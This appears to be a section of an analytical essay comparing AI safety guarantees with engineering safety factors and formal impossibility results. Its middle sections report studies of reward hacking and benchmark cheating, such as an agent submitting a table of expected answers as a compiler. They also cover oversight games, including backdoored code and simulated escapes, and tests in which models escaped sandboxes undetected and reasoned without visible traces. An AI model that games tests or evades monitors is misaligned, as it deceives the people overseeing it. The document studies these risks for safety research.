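| Steps taken | Load grows 10% a step, strength 5% | Both grow 10% | Load grows 5%, strength 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 6 million |
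| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,000 | Under 1 in a billion |
| 15 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 | Under 1 in a billion |

If the load grows faster than the strength, a bigger margin at the start only delays the point at which the average load exceeds the average strength. With a safety factor of 2, this happens after about 15 steps, and with a safety factor of 4, after about 30. If the strength grows faster, even a modest margin becomes a large one, and developers who got through the first few steps would face less risk at later ones.

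### Over-optimization and cheating

In AI, reward hacking is the part of the load that researchers can measure most easily. A system hacks its reward when it gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Steinhardt, with Alexander Pan and Kush Bhatia, tested in 2022 whether reward hacking gets worse as systems become more capable. In one of their simulations, they wanted cars to spend less time travelling but rewarded the AI for high average speed. Small networks merged cars onto a highway sensibly, but a larger one learned to hold cars on the slip road so that those already on the highway could go faster. In some simulations the change was sudden, and nobody would have predicted it from the smaller networks.

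The same year, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far developers can push a language model to please an imperfect reward model before its answers get worse. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimized against the imitations. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. When they simply chose the best-scoring of many answers, the gain in true quality closely followed

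$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 and 0.1, quality peaks at $d = 5$ and is back where it started at $d = 10$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Halving it doubles both distances and the height of the peak, so a better grader can withstand more optimization but still has a limit. More data need not remove that limit, because a model that predicts people's ratings perfectly has also learned which mistakes they fail to notice.

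Gao and his co-authors also found that a larger language model did not over-optimize more than a smaller one, and that its quality peaked at about the same distance. This is evidence against the simplest version of the self-weight analogy, since the damage depended more on how hard the researchers optimized than on the size of the model.

Results from 2026 also resist a simple trend. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 attempts in which AI agents had passed a test, most of them of programming or computer use. AI judges read the record of each attempt and looked for evidence that the agent had deliberately cheated in a way that affected the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for repairs to real software, they found:

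| Developer | Model, in order of release | Tasks passed | Share with confirmed cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

At each company, cheating rose with capability from the first model to the second, then fell with the next release. Part of the fall comes from how the researchers counted, because a model that stops cheating may fail the task, which then drops out of the comparison. But Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so most of the fall remains. Sol had cheated on 71 tasks, and Astra passed only eight fewer tasks than Sol overall, so Astra seems to have solved most of those 71 properly.

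The test conditions weren't the same for every model, and Luo and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive. A model that cheated in ways the judges couldn't recognise would also score well. Still, the rate fell from 68% to 0% in one release, which makes the cheating look more like a mistake that developers can correct than a load that comes automatically with capability.

Different tests give such different results that it is hard to compare models across them. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), but *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that its successor, Opus 4.6, cheated 76% of the time. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), four models cheated 78–100% of the time on one existing benchmark, whose tasks can't be done honestly, and at most 2% of the time on another. For reasons like these, the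 survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from such rates, though it does compare two models from the same family. DeepSeek-V3 cheated on 0.6% of tasks, while R1-Zero, a version given further reinforcement learning, cheated on 13.9%.

The studies agree much more about the effect of task difficulty. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that, for most models, cheating rose steadily as the tasks became harder. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that models rarely tried to cheat on easy programming problems, but nearly all of them tried on hard ones. A more capable model should therefore cheat less on any given task, because the task is easier for it, but people also give more capable models harder work.

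Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *SpecBench*. They asked agents to write 30 programs, from a small data reader to a complete operating system. They gave the agents tests of each feature but withheld tests that combined those features as a real user would. Every model did well on the visible tests. Stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden tests, so capability helped. But the drop also grew with the size of the program, and for the worst tenth of results it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. In one case, an agent submitted a 2,900-line table of the expected answers as its compiler.

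Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, and some of the gap reflects unfinished work instead of cheating. Still, the result shows how a safeguard could fall behind while models improve. If people respond to a better model by giving it programs ten times as long, the added length may widen the gap more than the better model narrows it. Giving the agents more time to refine their programs didn't reliably close the gap, and in several cases widened it.

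### Scaling laws for oversight

If people can't check a capable AI's work themselves, they can ask a weaker AI that they trust to help. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well this works as the systems involved become more capable. They had language models play four games in which one player tries to get past another. For each model, they calculated an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each role. The overseer's chance of winning depends on its rating $E_G$ and its opponent's rating $E_H$:

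$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A player 400 points ahead wins about 91% of the time. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its rating in a public contest between chatbots. The last column below estimates how often oversight would succeed against an AI 400 points above the overseer in general ability:

| Game | What more general ability does | Oversight succeeds |
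|---|---|---|
| Mafia, finding the secret enemy in a group | Helps both sides, the overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate, judging which of two AIs is right | Helps the judge, hardly changes the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code, finding a hidden flaw in a program | Helps both sides, the attacker more | 10.0% |
| Wargames, stopping an AI's simulated escape | Helps the overseer, hardly changes the AI | 9.4% |

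In three of the four games, the overseer's performance improved more with general ability than its opponent's did, which supports the view that safeguards will keep up. But the overseer's success rates are still low because it is much less capable than its opponent. The rate for debate is less impressive than it seems, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

Let $m_G$ and $m_H$ be the number of points each side gains in the game for each point of general ability $g$. If the overseer always trails the AI by $\delta$ points of general ability, its advantage in the game is

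$$A = A_0 + (m_G - m_H)\,g - m_G\,\delta$$

where $A_0$ is the advantage it would have over an equally able AI at $g = 0$. Suppose that the overseer now has an advantage of 400 points. If $m_G$ exceeds $m_H$ by 0.2, another 2,000 points of general ability on both sides raise its chance of winning from 91% to 99%. If $m_H$ is larger by the same amount, the chance drops to 50%. A widening gap $\delta$ also reduces the advantage, so an overseer with the better slope can still lose if AI developers move too far ahead of the systems they trust.

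Developers can try to keep the gap small by increasing capability in stages, with each approved AI overseeing the next. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. Against an AI 400 points more capable, the overseer wins half the time. If the increase is split into two stages of 200 points, the overseer wins 76% of the time at each stage and 58% of the time at both. Four stages would reduce the overall success rate to 52%, since every extra stage is another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues found that a single stage was best in games that strongly favour the attacker.

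These are simplified games, and the researchers told the models to misbehave instead of training them to. In the backdoor game, more capable attackers won more often because they were more likely to write a flaw that worked, not because they were better at hiding it. So this game, the only one in which the attacker gained more, doesn't show that deception itself improves faster than detection.

In a smaller experiment, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) used monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters to read the reasoning of models trained to exploit loopholes. Larger monitors caught more cheating, but going from 14 to 72 billion added little. Stronger models' cheating was harder to catch because they wrote better reasoning. Larger reward models aren't always better either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them on pairs of answers, one good and one deceptively attractive, and a model with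 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than some models less than half its size.

None of this shows how oversight performs in normal use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. Companies do use AI monitors, which are simpler, and some evidence now shows how these are changing.

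### Monitoring in 2026

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI, can read it along with a record of the model's actions. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly. Models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't seem to reduce monitorability much. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability* found that models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought.

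In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 interviews with experts to forecast how oversight might weaken. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published the forecast, then tracked the properties that make new models easy to monitor. By the end of the year, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

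凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any reasoning. The best earlier model could do this only for problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

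AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed-off environments for running software) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandboxes, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model AISI tested did so in 32% of its attempts. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos refused in 64% of its runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

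OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what influences how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes, two rough indicators of how hard it will be to monitor. The paper links the ability to work without written reasoning to better pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) and to some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

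The usual measure of pretraining is perplexity. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$th piece of a text of $N$ pieces, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without visible reasoning. This is the closest parallel yet found in AI to a bridge's own weight, because the same improvement makes a model more capable and weakens the safeguard of monitoring its reasoning.

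It may also explain why the outlook changed so quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that, by OpenAI's figures, pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3. OpenAI's more hopeful results of December 2025 therefore came at the end of a long period in which this part of the load had hardly grown.

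*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) traces some of the loss of monitorability to badly specified rewards, which developers can try to correct, so not all of the loss is an inevitable result of progress. But Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring of models' thoughts to keep getting harder.

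### Safeguards that improve with capability

The best evidence on the other side is that some safeguards also improve as AI does. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The experts could still get round the protections of every system they tested. These experts were also human, and human ability stays about the same from year to year, so the result doesn't show how the protections would hold up against attackers who improve as well.

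More capable models can also be better at doing what people ask. In the Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench tests, researchers told each model progressively more about a flaw they had planted in the task. Four of the five models exploited it less as they learned more. In BAITBENCH, a less specific instruction to produce valid results reduced cheating by only about 6 percentage points, from over 50%. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models and a better reward each reduced cheating, and that the two worked best together. The largest model with the better reward still cheated 11.9% of the time.

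Written reasoning may also be more reliable for monitoring hard tasks than easy ones. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) gave models problems with too many steps to solve without writing them down, then altered the written reasoning. In models of up to 14 billion parameters, the more capable ones followed their written steps more consistently and almost never silently corrected the change. If a model can't do a task without writing down its reasoning, a monitor can read that reasoning.

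These results are compatible with AISI's. Reading a model's reasoning can help catch the most dangerous tasks as long as the model can't do them without it. AISI estimates that the limit on what models can do without visible reasoning has risen almost sevenfold, from tasks that take a student about 6 minutes to tasks that take about 40. Nobody has a good estimate of how long sabotaging a research project would take. If it takes the equivalent of two hours, the limit only has to triple before a model could plan the sabotage without writing anything down. If it takes a month, reading the reasoning could remain useful for much longer.

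Looking inside a model may scale better than watching what it does. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that a more capable model can act aligned more convincingly in a test, but may be no better at keeping its reasons for doing so out of its internal workings. The load on interpretability tools, which are meant to read those workings, would then not grow in the same way. This argument is a good reason to develop the tools, but it isn't a measurement, and tools that work on today's models may need a lot of improvement to read more complicated ones.

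### The growth rates that would settle it

The amount of work that AIs do is another part of the load. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, a researcher who studied the incident said that AI agents now produce too much activity for people to monitor without using more AI. Let $N$ be the number of actions that AIs take in a day, $b$ the share that are harmful, $m$ the share of harmful actions that the safeguards miss, and $s$ the average damage that each one does. The expected damage per day is

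$$N\,b\,m\,s$$

Suppose AIs take a million actions a day, 1 in 10,000 is harmful ($b$), and monitors miss a tenth of the harmful ones ($m$). Ten harmful actions a day get through. A year later, better training has halved $b$ and better monitoring has halved $m$, but people have given the AIs ten times as much work. Now 25 get through, because the load has grown tenfold while $b \times m$ has fallen only fourfold. To keep the damage from growing, $b \times m$ would have to fall by a factor of ten, or by more if each harmful action did more damage.

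Researchers would settle the dispute over growth if they could measure $b \times m$ and $N \times s$ across several generations of AI. If $b \times m$ keeps falling faster than $N \times s$ rises, developers can rely on limited assurances, and their margins can even widen. If it falls more slowly, larger margins will only delay the failure, and the case for a technique that doesn't depend on capability is stronger. But the formula treats harmful actions as independent events. If an AI were deliberately looking for actions that its monitors miss, $m$ could jump once it found one, and earlier averages would be a poor guide.

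Most existing studies measure only one of these quantities, and they often change the test or its conditions between models. A useful series of studies would plant the same kinds of misbehaviour in each generation of models and hold the rate of false alarms constant. It would use only overseers that developers already had good reason to trust, because a monitor as capable as the AI it watches may share its faults. It would also need a common measure of capability, so that researchers could compare how fast each quantity grows as capability increases.

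In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes perplexity for that purpose, and he has published OpenAI's figures. The figures are a useful start, but perplexity covers only pretraining, and it is hard to compare across companies because their models use different data and divide up text differently. It also doesn't translate directly into abilities. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

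## Whether a guarantee with no upper limit can exist

Critics of the guarantee say that no engineering discipline certifies anything for an unlimited load. This is true wherever safety depends on strength, because enough force will break any material. But engineers and scientists have sometimes argued that something would stay safe however large a particular quantity became. These arguments depend on identifying what limits the load.

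### Parts that yield on purpose

A fuse protects a lamp by melting when the current gets too high, and some buildings have parts that do a similar job in earthquakes. After the Christchurch earthquakes, IPENZ (2011), New Zealand's institution of professional engineers, explained that it would cost too much to make every building strong enough for the largest earthquake it will ever face. Some buildings will therefore face forces above their design load. Since the 1970s, engineers there have prepared for this by choosing which parts will give way first, a method called capacity design.

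Suppose one link in a chain is made of soft steel that starts to stretch at a pull of 100 kN. The steel hardens as it stretches, so the link may end up resisting 150 kN. The other links never carry more than that, because pulling harder only stretches the soft link further. If each of them can hold 150 kN, no pull can break them until the soft link has no stretch left.

Paulay, in *Seismic Design in Reinforced Concrete*, a 1988 review of New Zealand practice, gives a rule for the strong links. In simplified form it is

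$$S_{\text{strong}} \ge \lambda\,\omega\,S_{\text{weak}}$$

where $S$ is strength. The factor $\lambda$, typically 1.25 to 1.6, allows for the weak part turning out stronger than its nominal value. The factor $\omega$, which is 1.3 to 1.9 for columns, allows for forces shifting around the building as it shakes. With values of 1.5 and 1.6, a column that meets a beam of strength 100 needs a strength of 240.

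In a frame building, the beams are the weak links and the columns are the strong ones. Suppose the top of a ten-storey building sways by 30 cm. If the beams bend on every floor, each storey moves by about 3 cm. If the columns of one storey give way instead, that storey moves by almost the full 30 cm, and the floors above may come down on it. Paulay writes that the designer can "tell the structure what to do" however severe the earthquake is.

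Capacity design limits the force on the columns, but not how far the building moves. Stronger shaking bends the beams further, and eventually they break. Priestley notes in *Performance Based Seismic Design* that damage depends on how far parts bend and has no clear relationship to their strength. How far a part can safely bend depends on details such as height. Of two bridge columns with different heights but the same cross-section and reinforcement, one could bend nearly twice as far as the other, relative to the point at which each began to yield.

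Even buildings that behave as intended can be a financial loss. After the 1995 Kobe earthquake in Japan, some frame buildings with weak beams and strong columns were still standing, but they had yielded in so many places that repairing them often wasn't worth the cost.

The earthquake of February 2011 shook central Christchurch harder than designers had assumed. Most modern concrete buildings there yielded in the intended places, and people got out. But *Structural Performance of Christchurch CBD Buildings in the 22 February 2011 Aftershock*, from New Zealand's Department of Building and Housing, reports that stairs collapsed in several modern multi-storey buildings. A staircase joins two floors that move relative to each other, so limiting the force in the columns doesn't protect it. By September 2014, crews had demolished 150 of the city's larger buildings.

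Capacity design therefore gives a guarantee with no upper limit, but only about the force on the protected parts. It doesn't guarantee that the building will survive every earthquake.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the Second World War, scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air react together, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to continue the reaction. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three of the project's scientists set out the calculations and concluded that no self-sustaining reaction was likely "whatever the temperature to which a section of the atmosphere may be heated".

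The scientists compared two rates at each temperature $T$. Let $G(T)$ be the energy that the nuclear reactions would produce each second, and $L(T)$ the energy that the hot air would lose. Air this hot contains loose electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The fire goes out if

$$F(T) = \frac{L(T)}{G(T)} > 1$$

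The scientists called this ratio a safety factor. If it is above 1 at every temperature, nobody has to know how hot a future bomb might be.

Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the scientists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they came close enough to touch, that every reaction released as much energy as the most energetic likely one, and that all of this energy stayed where it was released. For comparison, experiments with neutrons had shown that a nitrogen nucleus presented a target at most about a sixteenth the size they assumed.

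Even on these assumptions the losses always exceeded the gains, but the safety factor fell to about 1.6 at a temperature of roughly 100 billion degrees, which the scientists found disquieting. They added that no bomb then under consideration could get enough air that hot. It would have to heat a ball of air nearly 60 metres in radius, which would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of material. The first atomic bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. As the hot region grew, its electrons would also lose more energy in collisions with the radiation, which would help to stop the reaction.

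The scientists ended the report by calling for more work, because they thought the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment. They couldn't completely rule out a less simple way for the air to burn. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still spread enough radioactive contamination to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

The scientists' factor of 1.6 only had to cover mistakes in their physics, because nitrogen behaves the same way in every explosion. American engineers, by contrast, multiply live loads by 1.6 to allow for some loads being heavier than others. If the reactions produced energy 60% faster than the scientists assumed, the margin would disappear.

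An argument that covers every temperature can still be wrong if it leaves out a reaction, and physicists have made this kind of mistake. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

### The heaviest possible rain

Dam engineers used an upper limit that had much less scientific support. For more than 75 years, Americans have built their most hazardous dams to survive the flood from the "probable maximum precipitation", which was officially defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given place, area, duration and time of year. A dam that survives this flood should be safe in any storm. The US National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a report by an expert committee, reports more than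 16,000 high-hazard dams and 50 nuclear power plants in the country.

Forecasters estimated the maximum from records of extreme storms. They judged where else each storm could have happened, then increased its rainfall to allow for wetter air. For example, if a storm dropped 500 mm of rain from air holding 50 mm of water, and the air at that place could hold 60 mm, they would multiply the rainfall by 60/50 to get 600 mm.

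The committee found that neither computer models nor observations supported the assumption that rainfall rises in proportion to the water in the air. It considered the adjustment a plausible safety factor but one without a solid scientific foundation. The records are also thin, and estimates for much of the eastern United States depend heavily on how far people think one storm could have moved. According to a measurement from a mason jar, that storm dropped 780 mm of rain in four and a half hours near Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942.

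Real storms have exceeded some of the estimated maximums for rainfall. Low estimates could explain this, but the committee also doubted that rainfall has a maximum. According to slides from the National Academies, no theory based on first principles has shown that a limit exists or how high it would be.

The committee therefore proposed a new definition, the depth of rain that has an extremely low chance of being exceeded in any year, for a stated climate. It left government agencies and the dam safety profession to set the exact chance. By rough estimates, the existing figures correspond to annual chances between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. Across 16,000 dams, a chance of 1 in 10,000 would mean one or two catastrophic failures a year, which the committee thought the public would probably not accept. At 1 in 10 million, there would be about one every 600 years.

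Some disciplines do give guarantees with no upper limit, so the premise that none do is too strong, but each of these guarantees depends on something that limits the danger. In capacity design a yielding beam limits the force, and in hot air the loss of energy stops the fire. The dam engineers, by contrast, assumed a limit without knowing what caused it, and had to replace it with a probability. Cryptographic proofs can also have no upper limit. With the one-time pad, for example, an intercepted message fits every possible original of the same length equally well. An AI technique that worked at every level of capability would probably need something similar to stop the danger from growing with the AI's ability.

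### Programs that no checker can judge

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that completely containing a superintelligence is mathematically impossible. The argument starts from the halting problem: Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Suppose a perfect harm checker could tell whether any program would harm people. Take any program $T$ and write a new one that first runs $T$ in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when $T$ stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether $T$ stops. This would work for every $T$ and would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

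The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that has to judge every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that developers need to understand only the particular program they are building. Some programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem.

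Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, noting that engineers already verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they assume that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER answers that designers could build one not to run arbitrary programs, and that it wouldn't need to run them to solve the problems people care about. This seems right. CSER adds that an AI's behaviour could still be far too complicated to predict in practice, which is a separate problem.

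A checker could also approve only the programs it can prove safe. The theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, which would never approve a harmful program but would reject some harmless ones. In practice, it might never approve a superintelligence that anyone wanted to use.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest making such proofs part of the design. They accept that nobody can verify that an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that developers can build aligned AIs from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They also want every AI to be guaranteed to finish within a finite number of steps. However, combining harmless operations can still cause harm, so the proof would have to cover the combinations as well. For example, bleach and an acid cleaner can each be used safely, but mixing them gives off a poisonous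 gas.

Real computers also have finite memory. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has $2^n$ possible states, so if it receives no outside input, within $2^n$ steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and start repeating itself. In principle, somebody could run it for that long to find out which. But this is impractical even for a single kilobyte of memory, which has about $10^{2466}$ possible states, compared with about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

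Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, but argues that this is not enough. An AI that rewrites itself becomes a new system, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a permanent certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing (a "narrow" system, in the paper's terms).

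This conclusion is stronger than what the theorem proves. Suppose an AI can rewrite everything except a small program that blocks any bank transfer over £100. If the AI cannot bypass that program, its developers can prove once that no future version will make a larger transfer. Gumbau Mezquita would say this kind of shield sacrifices generality, and it does, but the AI could still learn a great deal.

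### Worst cases without assumptions

Steinhardt's objection to worst-case guarantees rests on a different result, the no-free-lunch theorem. To see why it holds, suppose a learner has seen 20 zeros and ones and must predict the next one. Half of all possible patterns that begin with those 20 digits continue with a zero, and half with a one. Any method is therefore right half the time on average over the patterns, and any fixed rule has some pattern on which it is always wrong.

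Christiano replied that low regret, or doing nearly as well as the best adviser, is a sensible goal even in the worst case. Another participant thought worst-case problems were too easy, since a brute-force search does as well as anything else in the worst case. Steinhardt answered that people need an acceptable result, and the best result available in the worst case usually isn't acceptable. He had tried combining a few statistical assumptions with worst-case reasoning about everything else, but the assumptions were unrealistic and the method was too brittle to use.

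Christiano's reply shows that some worst-case goals are achievable, but ordinary regret bounds are poorly suited to catastrophes. The bound given earlier allows about 107 extra mistakes in 10,000 predictions, which would be fine for weather forecasts but not if any one mistake could be fatal.

The bound improves if one adviser is always right. The learner can then follow the majority of the advisers who haven't yet been wrong. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of those advisers were wrong, and it drops the ones who were. With 1,000 advisers, it makes at most nine mistakes, however many predictions it has to make. This guarantee has no upper limit on time, but all nine mistakes could be catastrophic.

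### Nayebi's limits and a smaller target

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the limits of alignment and what is possible within them. His *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* (2025) summarises two papers. The first treats alignment as a conversation in which $N$ agents, some human and some AI, try to agree about $M$ objectives, such as honesty and harmlessness. They exchange messages until, with high probability, their expectations about every objective are close.

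Nayebi assumes that the agents are perfectly rational and cooperative and have unlimited computing power. Even so, in the worst case the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

$$M N^2$$

Going from 10 objectives to 1,000 therefore multiplies the minimum by 100, and doubling the number of agents multiplies it by four. (If the AIs need to agree only with people and not with one another, doubling the agents only doubles it.)

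Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the resources needed also grow in proportion to $D$, the number of different situations that could matter. This number is often enormous. A task with 50 yes-or-no features has about $10^{15}$ possible situations. For agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling, the resources needed can grow exponentially with $D$ when rare events matter. In one of Nayebi's examples, they exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is unavoidable in large tasks, because nobody has the resources to check every rare case.

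These are worst-case limits, and human values may be easier to learn than the worst case. For example, someone who knows that stealing apples is wrong doesn't need to be taught separately that stealing pears is wrong. The limits also apply to agreement about every objective, whereas a safety guarantee only has to prevent catastrophes. Nayebi similarly recommends that developers aim for a few simple objectives rather than all human values.

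The target in the second paper is corrigibility. Nayebi first proves that no single unrestricted reward can satisfy all the requirements of corrigibility in general. The proposed AI instead has five separate scores, in strict order of priority:

1. It waits for a person's approval.
2. It keeps its off switch working.
3. It tells the truth.
4. It avoids large or irreversible effects.
5. It does its task.

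Developers can enforce the order because each score has a maximum. Suppose the task score can't exceed 1 and any interference with the off switch lowers the second score by at least 0.1. If developers multiply the second score by 11, interference lowers the total by at least 1.1, so no success at the task can make up for it. If the task score had no maximum, a large enough success could make up for the interference, whatever the multiplier.

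Nayebi proves that an AI choosing the best action by these scores will be corrigible, in a model where the AI and the person each know things the other doesn't. The result holds over many steps and doesn't depend on how rational the person is. If the AI makes errors in planning or in learning the scores, the chance of failure rises only in proportion to those errors.

In this model, better planning makes the AI safer, contrary to the usual worry. But a more capable AI might be better at exploiting errors in a badly learned score. Nayebi's theorem applies to an AI that actually optimizes the five scores, and developers don't yet know how to train one reliably. Another result guarantees only that the chance of losing control stays strictly below 1, so the chance could still be 99%.

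A reader also objected to the strict order of priority. An AI that is never completely certain its first priority is met might ignore all the others, because it could always do something to make meeting the first slightly more likely. Nayebi answered that the first four scores test the AI's next step and don't require long-range predictions. For example, the AI can satisfy the first completely by waiting. The reader accepted this but still thought it would be hard to get an actual AI to be that short-sighted about safety.

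Nayebi also uses the halting problem to prove that nobody can verify that an arbitrary, possibly hacked AI will behave safely over an unlimited time. Verification is feasible over a fixed number of steps, so Nayebi recommends checking for a short period and then checking again. Developers similarly renew their assurances at each level of capability, but Nayebi's assurances would expire after a period of time.

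### A theorem about debate

In debate, two AIs argue for different answers in front of a human judge. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that this could let a judge with limited ability settle questions far too hard to answer alone. If both AIs argue as well as possible, the judge can get the right answer to any question that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take an astronomically long time. ("Reasonable" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.)

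Suppose one AI gives the result of a trillion-step calculation and a second AI says it is wrong. The first AI has to state what the computer's memory would contain halfway through. If its result is wrong, at least one half of the calculation must contain a mistake, and the second AI challenges that half. They then divide that half in the same way. After 40 rounds only one step is left, since $2^{40}$ is slightly more than a trillion, and the judge checks that step.

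If an AI lies about a calculation, one half of its account must be false, whatever it says about the halfway point. An honest opponent that can do the whole calculation can find the false half. If the first AI is honest, neither half is false, so the opponent has nothing to find. The guarantee therefore holds however capable the lying AI is.

It does need a judge who checks the last step correctly and ignores everything else, including flattery and threats. The question must also break down into steps that the judge can check. Arithmetic can be broken down this way, but it is much harder to do for a question such as whether an economic policy is wise.

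The theorem also assumes that training produces AIs that argue almost perfectly. In practice, the honest AI might detect that a long argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step, or the two AIs might learn to cooperate against the judge. The theorem covers only the answers given in a debate, so an AI that has learned to win debates honestly could still behave differently outside them.

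### The machine that stays off

An AI that always shuts itself down shows that a guarantee with no upper limit can exist, though Shah set that AI aside as useless in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. The remaining dispute is over how much useful work an AI can do without losing the guarantee. Alfonseca and colleagues likewise warn that the most secure form of containment could make an AI useless.

The learner with 1,000 advisers shows how this trade works. Suppose each adviser is a possible rule about what the AI may do, and one of the rules is correct. The AI acts alone only when all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise asks a person, who always answers correctly. It now makes no mistakes at all, instead of up to nine. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so it asks at most 999 questions. The table shows what happens when the AI faces a million different situations:

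| What the developers know | Most questions the AI might ask | Situations it can handle alone |
|---|---|---|
| The correct rule is one of 10 | 9 | At least 99.999% |
| The correct rule is one of 1,000 | 999 | At least 99.9% |
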